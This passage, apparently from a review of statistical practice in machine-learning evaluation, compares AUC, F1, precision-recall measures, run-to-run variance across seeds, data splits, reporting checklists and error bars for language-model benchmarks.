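The network's AUC on Irony had a range of 3.4 points, wider than the range of its accuracy on any other dataset. The wider range may not be due to the metric, because Irony also differs from the other datasets in its task and class balance, and discarding sentences left less data for training. Zhang and Wallace do not report the network's accuracy on Irony or its AUC on any other dataset, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the metric and how much from the data.

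Calculating both metrics from the same runs can separate them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated text, does this for five seeds on 53,738 texts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 92.20% with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. AUC was 94.53% with a standard deviation of 1.20 points. With only five seeds, this difference between the standard deviations could easily be chance.

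The paper attributes the larger figure to ranking metrics being sensitive to calibration, which is how well scores match true probabilities. This is doubtful because, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out, rescaling the scores doesn't change AUC if their order stays the same. Calibration could matter only if it differed between parts of the test set, such as texts from different generators.

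### Averaged and pooled AUC

In cross-validation, researchers can calculate AUC on each fold and average the results, or pool the scores from all folds into a single ranking and calculate AUC once. The two methods give the same accuracy when the folds are equal in size, but they can give very different AUCs.

| | Positives | Negatives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1 |
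| Fold 2 | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 |
| Both folds pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.75 |

Each model ranks its own fold perfectly, so the averaged AUC is 1. Pooling the folds gives 16 pairs of one positive and one negative. The eight pairs within folds are in the right order, and so are the four that compare a positive from fold 1 with a negative from fold 2. The four that compare a positive from fold 2 with a negative from fold 1 are in the wrong order, so the pooled AUC is 12/16.

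When AUC is computed on the pooled scores from ten-fold cross-validation, with equal class proportions in every fold, 90% of the positive-negative pairs compare scores from two different trained models. This probably adds run-to-run variance for neural networks, because a seed that shifts all the scores in one fold lowers the pooled AUC even if every network ranks its own fold well. Zhang and Wallace averaged AUC over folds, so their Irony results do not include this effect.

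Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, report a 12-point gap between average and pooled AUC on real text. They used four-fold cross-validation to test a support vector machine trained to recognise one topic in a collection of Reuters news stories, 2.5% of which were positive. The fold AUCs were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%. The pooled AUC was only 80%, because only two of the four models had scores on a similar scale. A reader could easily mistake a gap this large for the difference between a good method and a poor one.

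At the time, one interface of WEKA, a popular machine-learning toolkit, computed AUC from pooled scores, while another averaged it over folds. Forman and Scholz informally checked dozens of articles and found that most did not say which method they used. They recommend averaging, unless the researcher wants to penalise models whose scores are not comparable across folds.

Averaging AUC across folds requires at least one positive in every fold, since AUC is undefined without one. If 20 positives fall at random into ten folds, the chance that some fold has none is about 79%. With 50 positives it is about 5%. Stratified folds, which all have the same class proportions, prevent this, but they are not always possible when a text can have several labels.

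F1 has a similar problem. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are positive:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP counts the positives that the classifier finds, FP the false alarms and FN the positives it misses. On another Reuters topic with only 15 positives among 1,504 stories, the classifier found 14 of them and raised 19 false alarms. Forman and Scholz calculated F1 in three ways from the same four folds:

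| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Add up the counts over the folds, then compute F1 once | 58% |
| Compute F1 on each fold, then average | 69% |
| Average precision and recall over the folds, then combine them | 73% |

In a simulation of a million ten-fold cross-validations of classifiers with a known F1, computing F1 from counts added up across the folds was almost unbiased. The other methods were biased, especially when positives were rare. One cause is that a classifier may label nothing as positive in a fold. In a third Reuters example, this happened in one of four folds, and the average F1 was 67% if that fold counted as zero and 89% if the software skipped it. The recommendation is therefore to pool the counts for F1, but to average AUC over the folds.

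### An average over pairs

Accuracy is an average over sentences, and each sentence contributes 0 or 1 regardless of the other sentences in the test set. AUC is an average over pairs of one ironic and one non-ironic sentence, so an ironic sentence's contribution depends on the scores of all the non-ironic ones. AUC therefore cannot be split into an independent contribution from each sentence.

This rules out several tools that work for accuracy. The binomial formula does not give the standard error of an AUC. Three other tools start from errors on single examples: Jordan's formula for run-to-run variance, Bengio and Grandvalet's decomposition, and the theory of Eve and colleagues, including their redundancy check for when to stop splitting.

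A standard replacement for the binomial formula, which Knopov and Shvai use, is a method by DeLong and colleagues. For each positive, it finds the share of negatives with lower scores, and for each negative, the share of positives with higher scores. If V₁ and V₀ are the variances of these shares across the positives and the negatives, then

Var(AUC) ≈ V₁/m₁ + V₀/m₀

The rarer class usually determines how precise an AUC estimate is. Kua and colleagues' test set has 1,446 essays, but only about 98 positives. If V₁ and V₀ are similar, the positives contribute about 14 times as much variance as the negatives. A single BERT model had an AUC of 0.669 with a 95% interval from 0.617 to 0.718, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. For the accuracy of always predicting "no" on the same essays, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points.

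Methods that treat each run's AUC as a single observation still work. A researcher can apply a t-test to the AUCs of 20 runs, just as they would to 20 accuracies.

### Hand's objection

AUC has the advantage of not requiring a threshold. Hand (2009) argues in *Measuring classifier performance* that it still involves an implicit assumption about how serious false positives are relative to false negatives, and that this assumption differs between classifiers.

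If a missed positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to flag any case with a probability above 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 50%. Each threshold therefore corresponds to a ratio of how bad the two errors are. When the ratio is unknown, a researcher can average the loss over a range of plausible ratios. Hand shows that AUC is equivalent to such an average, with each threshold weighted by how many examples the classifier scores near it. A classifier with most of its scores around 0.1 is judged mainly as if misses were nine times as bad as false alarms, and one with most of its scores around 0.5 as if they were equally bad. But how bad each error is depends on the problem and should be the same for both classifiers. Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one fixed distribution of ratios for every classifier.

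Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's result assumes that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They suppose instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen example and that all cost ratios are equally likely, on a scale where c is the cost of one kind of mistake as a share of the two costs combined. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of positives and negatives, then

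expected loss = 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC) + (π₀² + π₁²)/2

This expected loss depends on the classifier only through its AUC, so it evaluates all classifiers in the same way. However, it makes the strange assumption that the user picks thresholds without regard to costs. As a result, even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4 when the classes are of equal size.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, answer that the problem remains even when costs are not mentioned. AUC is also a linear function of average accuracy over thresholds drawn from the classifier's own scores, so the thresholds again differ between classifiers. Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept AUC as coherent for screening, where a fixed share of cases gets a closer look and that share determines the threshold. But AUC then treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally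 likely, which they think is seldom if ever appropriate.

Flach and colleagues argue more convincingly that the objection does not affect AUC as a measure of ranking. AUC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, which means the same thing for every classifier. Researchers comparing learning procedures on a benchmark, with no application in mind, can report it without assuming how serious a false positive is relative to a false negative. Someone who knows how serious each error is should measure the loss at the threshold they will use.

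If two ROC curves cross, the classifier with the larger AUC may be worse over almost the whole range of thresholds that people will use. Hand cites a study in which a single classifier had the best curve throughout on only one of ten datasets.

### Precision-recall curves for rare positives

When positives are rare, many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve to the ROC curve. Researchers often approximate the area under it with average precision, the mean of the precision at each positive in the ranking. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can give a deceptive impression of reliability on strongly imbalanced data.

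*Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUC can be misleading under severe class imbalance. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on detecting a heart condition, provides an example. With 471 negatives for every positive, a false positive rate of 1% looks excellent on an ROC curve but means 4.7 false alarms per real case, so precision cannot exceed about 18%. The paper uses average precision to select models and reports AUC beside it.

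Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, dispute this. They simulated classifiers of fixed skill on datasets with 1, 10 or 50% positives. The median AUC stayed the same, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. A random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on any dataset, but its precision-recall area equals the share of positives. They suggest that readers who care mainly about the highest-scoring examples calculate AUC only over the part of the curve with a low false positive rate, such as below 10%.

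McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that the two areas differ in which mistakes they emphasise. Take six examples in order of falling score, with P for a positive and N for a negative, and correct one mistake by swapping two neighbours:

| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| N P P N P N | 5/9 | 0.59 |
| Swap at the top: P N P N P N | 6/9 | 0.76 |
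| Swap lower down: N P P P N N | 6/9 | 0.64 |

Both corrections raise AUC by the same amount, but the one at the top raises average precision more than three times as much as the other. This emphasis on the top is useful for a search engine or a moderator who reads only the first few results. It is harmful when missing a positive is the more serious mistake, because the positives most likely to be missed have low scores. McDermott and colleagues also show that selecting models by the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups in which positives are more common. In their experiments on real data, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives and clearer where the rates differed more.

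The choice should therefore depend on how people will use the scores, not only on how rare the positives are. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. But Saito and Rehmsmeier's practical concern is still valid, because a reader who sees only an AUC of 0.95 cannot tell how many false alarms to expect. Reporting precision at a realistic threshold and the share of positives would provide that information.

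The choice of metric can change which model ranks higher. In Kua and colleagues' main runs, BERT-base had a higher AUC than MentalRoBERTa, a model pretrained further on mental-health forums (0.669 against 0.646), but a lower area under the precision-recall curve (0.128 against 0.149).

### AUC over several seeds

AUC removes the effect of the threshold, but a network trained with a new seed still ranks the sentences differently. Kua and colleagues fine-tuned seven pretrained models, first with seed 42 and then with five seeds on a longer, gentler training schedule.

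| Model | AUC, seed 42 | AUC, average of five seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.026 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.620 | 0.661 | 0.005 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.667 | 0.637 | 0.016 |
| BioBERT | 0.670 | 0.651 | 0.017 |
| MentalBERT | 0.619 | 0.671 | 0.007 |
| MentalRoBERTa | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.011 |
| StressRoBERTa | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.006 |

MentalBERT ranked last with seed 42 but first on average over five seeds. With seed 42 it trailed BERT-base by 5 points, a difference significant at the 5% level before correction for multiple comparisons, but on average it led by 0.8 points. StressRoBERTa's lead over RoBERTa-base with seed 42 also reversed on average. The significance test, a paired version of DeLong's method, accounts only for variation from the choice of test essays. A lucky seed can therefore produce a significant result even when the procedure is no better,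 as happened with the bootstrap test in Reimers and Gurevych's experiments.

The change of schedule may explain part of these reversals, but not the differences among the five later runs. BERT-base ranked first of the seven models in three of those runs and last in one. Its average is 0.8 points below MentalBERT's, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so five seeds are too few to tell which model is better. If the standard deviations in the table are right, detecting a one-point difference between the two models would take about 57 runs of each.

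One of the paper's conclusions does not depend on the seed. A logistic regression on six facts about each child, such as sex, social class and teachers' ratings of behaviour, had an AUC of 0.737, 6.6 points above the best five-seed average.

Knopov and Shvai split the variance of a run's AUC into σ² + v, where σ² comes from differences in true AUC between runs and v from the limited number of test examples. A larger test set would shrink only v, so replication would still be needed.

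They also consider how to show that two procedures are equally good, which a non-significant difference cannot do. Their test requires the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely within a margin chosen in advance. In an earlier study of image models, Knopov trained each of two methods twice and found AUCs within 0.6 points of each other. With a margin of one point and that much variation between runs, two runs per method would confirm equivalence only about 3% of the time. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance of confirming it would take about 12 runs per method.

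## Surveys of published practice and the dispute over reporting

A reliable comparison of two classifiers can take a dozen runs of each, and most published papers report far fewer. In 2020 Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux asked authors at two leading machine-learning conferences how they ran their experiments, and published the answers in *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied. According to Varoquaux's summary, studies typically reported four results per model and task to measure variance, and around half used a different seed for each experiment.

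Four runs per side give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two standard deviations, and less if the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs. Smaller improvements will usually go undetected. In the survey, authors who tuned typically tried fewer than 50 settings, and almost half of them tuned by hand.

Steven Bethard's *We need to talk about random seeds* examined 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, and classified more than half as using seeds in risky ways. Zhou and colleagues note that 24 of the 85 relied on a single fixed seed. Bethard also counts it as risky to compare models by varying only the seed, which is close to what Reimers and Gurevych recommend, so the larger figure does not measure how many papers ignored run-to-run variance.

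*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent count from software engineering. It covers a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Two reviewers read each paper. The denominators in the table vary because some questions did not apply to every paper.

| Practice | Papers |
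|---|---|
| Gave any measure of spread over folds or repetitions | 32 of 83 |
| Used significance tests | 46 of 101 |
| Corrected for running several tests | 28 of 46 |
| Reported AUC | 53 of 97 |
| Reported accuracy | 38 of 97 |
| Linked to their code | 19 of 101 |

Only 39% of the relevant papers gave any measure of spread (95% interval about 28% to 49%). Some of those measures would have described the spread between folds, which is a poor guide to how much a new seed would change the average. The most common number of folds was ten, and the most common number of repetitions was one.

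The missing corrections matter because papers that used significance tests ran a median of 24. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, 24 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 71% of the time. More than a third of the papers still reported accuracy, although buggy components are nearly always a small minority.

Cross-validation seems to be uncommon in some fields. Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 220 systematic reviews of machine learning in healthcare, covering 10,963 studies. Fewer than 14% of the studies reportedly used cross-validation. The true share could be higher if some reviews did not record the method, and a study with plenty of data may not need it. But Eve and colleagues also cite a review of 62 studies on chest images of COVID-19 patients. Most of these studies had a high risk of bias, and testing on a single held-out set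 was one of the three main causes.

### Published gains and the noise around them

Bouthillier and colleagues compared the noise they had measured with the progress that papers reported. They plotted published scores by year from Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on each benchmark. They drew a band around the scores for the standard deviation σ of a single result and a wider band for the lead needed for significance, then marked each new record as probably significant or not.

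The average improvement was about 2σ. If two methods have the same σ and k independent runs each, their test requires a lead of

1.645 × √(2σ²/k)

The difference needed for significance is 2.3σ when each method has one run and 1.6σ when each has two. An average published gain therefore falls just short of significance with one run each but would reach it with two.

The formula may be too strict for scores on a shared test set, where examples that are hard for both methods affect both scores. A series of small gains can also be real progress even if no single gain is significant. Ten improvements of half a standard deviation each add up to five standard deviations, which is far outside the noise.

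Reruns of published systems give more direct evidence. In *Questionable Answers in Question Answering Research*, Crane (2018) reran a neural network for question answering while changing details that papers seldom report, such as software version and random seed. The scores could vary by more than most of the incremental improvements published for the task. Crane concluded that releasing source code does not make a result reproducible unless the authors also describe the computing environment.

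In *Rethinking Complex Neural Network Architectures for Document Classification*, Adhikari, Ram and colleagues (2019) asked whether recent networks for classifying whole documents needed to be so complicated. One such network, the hierarchical attention network (HAN), summarises each sentence and then combines the summaries. Their own model was a simple BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, with added regularisation that included ignoring random words during training. They reimplemented most of the competing networks, tuned them, and ran each with five seeds. Their table gives average test scores with standard deviations over seeds.

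| Model | Reuters news (F1) | Paper abstracts (F1) | IMDB reviews (accuracy) | Yelp reviews (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.1 | 69.1 | 42.4 | 59.6 |
| Kim's network | 80.8 ± 0.3 | 51.4 ± 1.3 | 42.7 ± 0.4 | 66.1 ± 0.6 |
| HAN | 85.2 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 0.6 | 51.2 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 0.1 |
| BiLSTM, no regularisation | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 69.6 ± 0.4 | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 68.4 ± 0.1 |
| BiLSTM, regularised | 87.0 ± 0.5 | 70.5 ± 0.5 | 52.8 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.1 |

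The regularised BiLSTM beats HAN on all four datasets by 0.8 to 2.5 points, which is more than variation between random seeds can explain. On the two review datasets, sampling of test documents is also unlikely to explain the lead. The IMDB test set has about 13,600 reviews, so each accuracy has a binomial standard error of about 0.4 points, and the lead on that dataset is 1.6 points.

The support vector machine also beats HAN on the first two datasets, with untuned default settings. It beats Kim's network by 5 points on Reuters but loses to it by 6.5 on Yelp. Kim's network usually won in Zhang and Wallace's comparison on short sentences, but the Reuters result shows that this doesn't hold for all kinds of text.

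### Fixed test sets or many splits

Many benchmarks come with a standard split into training and test data. In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested how much the ranking of systems depends on that split. They reran nine part-of-speech taggers (programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on) from 2000 to 2018, all of which had reported state-of-the-art results on the same standard split. Some of the published rankings did not reliably reappear on randomly generated splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that researchers should compare systems on random splits.

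Bouthillier and colleagues make the same recommendation on statistical grounds. They argue that researchers want to know which method does better on the whole population of examples, and that a fixed test set is only a sample of it. Fixed test sets are usually defended because every method faces the same examples, but a lead smaller than the noise of one test set may disappear on another.

The best argument for fixed splits is that they let a researcher compare a new method with published scores without rerunning every older system. Adhikari and colleagues had to draw their own splits of the IMDB and Yelp data because earlier papers often did not report theirs. Their version of HAN scored 1.8 points above the published result on IMDB and 2.6 below it on Yelp, and they could not tell whether the data or the implementation was responsible.

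Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) objected to both positions in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. A random split puts very similar texts in the training and test sets, so it overestimates performance on new text, as a standard split does. They also tried deliberately difficult splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the most difficult of these often underestimated the error on newly collected text of the same kind. They recommend several independent test sets or, if those are unavailable, several biased splits.

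This objection is strong when the goal is to estimate how accurate a classifier will be in use. It is weaker when the goal is to compare two methods, because both can score too high and still rank in the right order. The ranking could be wrong if new text lowers one method's accuracy more than the other's, which random splits cannot reveal.

Dataset publishers could resolve much of the conflict between fixed and random splits by releasing, say, 20 random splits. Researchers could then compare their scores with published ones and still average over several splits. New test sets would require collecting new data, which costs more.

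### The best run, the average, or a curve

Bethard defends choosing the best seed when the goal is a good model, because a seed is a setting like the learning rate and pretrained language models can be very sensitive to it. It therefore makes sense to try several seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data. Dodge and colleagues found that the best of their many BERT runs rivalled some newer models with improved pretraining.

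In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) take the opposite view. They argue that choosing a seed after seeing validation or test results is defensible only if the same seed will also work in practical use, where no such results are available. The objection is fair when the model has to be retrained on new data, but it does not apply to someone who keeps and uses the selected model.

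Scores are not directly comparable when one paper reports its best run and another its average. On the paper abstracts, Adhikari and colleagues could not reproduce the published score of a competing network, SGM, so they copied it from the original paper. Their BiLSTM averaged 70.5, so it appears worse than SGM, whose copied score of 71.0 was a maximum, although a few of the BiLSTM's individual runs reached state-of-the-art scores.

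This advantage grows with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A team with a larger computing budget can therefore report a higher maximum for the same procedure.

*Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, proposes reporting a curve instead. For each number of trials n, the curve shows the expected validation score of the best of n trials. Here a trial is one training run with randomly chosen settings, a new seed, or both. In the invented example in the next table, procedure A averages 80 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and procedure B averages 79 with a standard deviation of 2.

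| Trials | A, expected best | B, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| 3 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| 5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| 10 | 80.8 | 82.1 |

A is better for someone who can run only one or two trials, and B is better for anyone who can run more. A paper that reports only the best of ten trials would not show this. Dodge and colleagues also used their curves to estimate how much tuning had gone into published results. In one case the baselines had been tuned too little, and in another they estimated that about 18 days of GPU time had gone unreported.

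A researcher does not have to repeat the whole search to draw the curve. If the N completed trials scored v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N, the estimate for the best of n is

Σᵢ vᵢ [ (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ ]

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list, with repeats allowed. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. Suppose three trials scored 70, 80 and 90. For the best of two, the formula gives 84.4 because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Their unbiased alternative doesn't allow repeats, so the possible maxima are 80, 90 and 90, which average 86.7. They also found that confidence intervals made by resampling the trials were poor.

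The correction fixes the calculation, but the curve still shows validation scores, and the best of many validation scores is partly luck. The curve is a good guide to what tuning will achieve on the validation data. To show that one procedure is better on new text, a researcher still needs test scores from several independent runs, each using its selected settings.

### Who can pay for replication

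Zhang and Wallace could ask researchers to replicate cross-validation because their network was small. Kirouane and Petrocheilos lacked the compute to run the roughly 11 seeds per configuration needed to confirm the largest effect in their Greek reasoning model. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40 seeds. A strict replication rule would keep such work out of journals or restrict it to companies with large computing budgets.

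Three runs of the repeated configuration were too few to estimate accuracy reliably, so the paper partly avoids the problem by concentrating on measures that were consistent across runs. In all three, the model reasoned entirely in Greek, and its average reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words.

Those who want more replication answer that researchers often use their computing time on the wrong runs. A study that trains 40 configurations once each could train eight configurations five times each in about the same computing time. Bouthillier and colleagues used 6.4 years of GPU time to compare replication designs, but other researchers can apply the results without repeating the work.

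Sharing trained models also saves other researchers from repeating the training. Knopov and Shvai studied variation between seeds using two public collections. One has 1,000 training runs of a small image classifier, each with a different seed. The other, MultiBERTs, has BERT models pretrained with 25 different seeds. They used one fine-tuned model per pretraining seed, because models that share a pretraining seed are not independent.

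A public collection of runs can serve as one side of a comparison. If the old and new methods have the same standard deviation s, the difference between their means has a standard error of 0.63s with five runs of each. With 25 public runs of the old method and five runs of the new one, the standard error falls to 0.49s without any extra training. This only works if the new runs use the same data and test set as the public ones, and researchers still have to train the new method five times.

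### Whether checklists change behaviour

Conferences have tried to improve reporting by making authors fill in a checklist. On the NeurIPS checklist, reprinted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors state whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. They should also name the sources of variability that the error bars capture, such as the train/test split or the initialisation. Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason, and the instructions, reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), include one example of an acceptable reason, that error bars "would be too computationally expensive".

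Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, offer the best evidence that checklists help. They analysed the answers for 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared ten items with an earlier baseline of 50 papers from 2018, which researchers had checked by hand. Authors reported eight of the ten more often after conferences introduced the checklist, including summary statistics such as means and error bars. About 77% of reviewers found the checklist at least somewhat useful.

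Comparing hand-checked papers with authors' own answers probably overstates the improvement. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure was 27.7% when at least one reviewer had checked. If authors overstate other items as much, some of the increases could be much smaller than they look. The answers also barely changed from one conference to the next, so any effect seems to have come at the start.

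Submissions with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, except that those with "yes" to everything fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box without checking. Careful authors may also write better papers, so the pattern does not show that reporting error bars gets a paper accepted.

They recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main language-processing conferences, bases its checklist partly on *Show Your Work*. It announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025.

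Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the 3,214 checklists that resulted. Among the main-track papers, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or very short. Of the 1,809 main-track checklists, 281 (15.5%) contained contradictory answers, such as "no" to using any datasets or code and then "yes" to documenting them. The abstract gives this figure as 6%.

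Counting words is a crude test, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. For example, "One run only, because of cost" is a clear answer in six words. The experiments section, which includes the question about error bars, had the fewest inadequate explanations, and only 2.8% of checklists contained contradictions in that section. Authors seem to take these questions more seriously than those about ethics and risks.

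The wording of the error-bar question is a bigger problem. It asks whether authors reported descriptive statistics "and is it transparent whether" the results are a maximum, a mean or a single run. An author who ran everything once and says so could reasonably answer "yes". Even honest answers would therefore not show how many papers included replicated experiments. Separate questions about the number of training runs, the number of data splits and the meaning of each ± sign would provide that information.

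### Error bars for language models

Developers usually train a large language model once and then test it on many benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Because these models choose words partly at random, a second attempt at the same question can give a different answer. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, n the number of questions and K the number of attempts at each. If the questions are independent, the variance of the average score is

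(1/n) × ( Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K )

The error in a benchmark score comes partly from which questions are in the benchmark and partly from randomness in the model's answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of 500 questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The standard error is 2.2 points with one attempt per question and 1.5 with five. More attempts can't bring it below 1.3 points without more questions.

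Questions are often not independent, because several may refer to the same passage. Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for these clusters. On some popular benchmarks, it is more than three times as large as the standard error that assumes independence. To compare two models, Miller recommends analysing the difference between their scores on each question, so that difficulty common to both models cancels out.

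These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that the resulting intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks. In the extreme case, if a model gets all 30 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, an alternative designed for proportions, runs from about 89% to 100%.

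Mathematics competitions are a common source of very small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert and colleagues gave models the same problems repeatedly with different seeds, which controlled answer generation, not training. Even averaged over five runs, scores remained unstable on AIME'24 (30 problems) and AMC'23 (40 problems), and to some extent on MATH500 (500 problems).

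In the formula above, randomness in the answers is greatest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem. An average of five runs then has a standard deviation of 4.1 points on 30 problems and 1.0 on 500. These figures leave out variation from the choice of problems, which repeating runs on the same set does not reduce. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that scores differed between computing clusters even when the model, seeds and generation settings were the same.

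The table lists what different error bars cover. "New examples" means test sentences or questions that the benchmark could have contained but does not.

| Error bar | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Range over replications on fixed folds (Zhang and Wallace) | Randomness in training | New folds, new examples, tuning |
| Standard deviation over seeds on one test set (Adhikari and colleagues) | Randomness in training | New splits, new examples, tuning |
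| Corrected standard error over repeated splits (Nadeau and Bengio) | Training, splits and, approximately, new examples | Tuning, unless repeated for each split |
| Standard error over questions (Miller) | New examples and randomness in answers | Training, choice of prompt, hardware |
| Spread over repeated answers (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Randomness in answers | New examples, training |

Someone choosing between two finished models can reasonably ignore the randomness in training. Every user of a model gets the same weights, so it doesn't matter to them that another training run might have turned out worse. An error bar computed over the benchmark's questions is close to what they need, provided the benchmark resembles their own use.

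A score difference larger than the usual error bar is not enough to show that a new training method produces better models, because retraining alone moved the score by more than that in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's experiment. A developer who cannot afford to retrain a large model can repeat the comparison on smaller ones, varying both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. It is still uncertain how well the spread in scores on small models predicts the spread on large ones.
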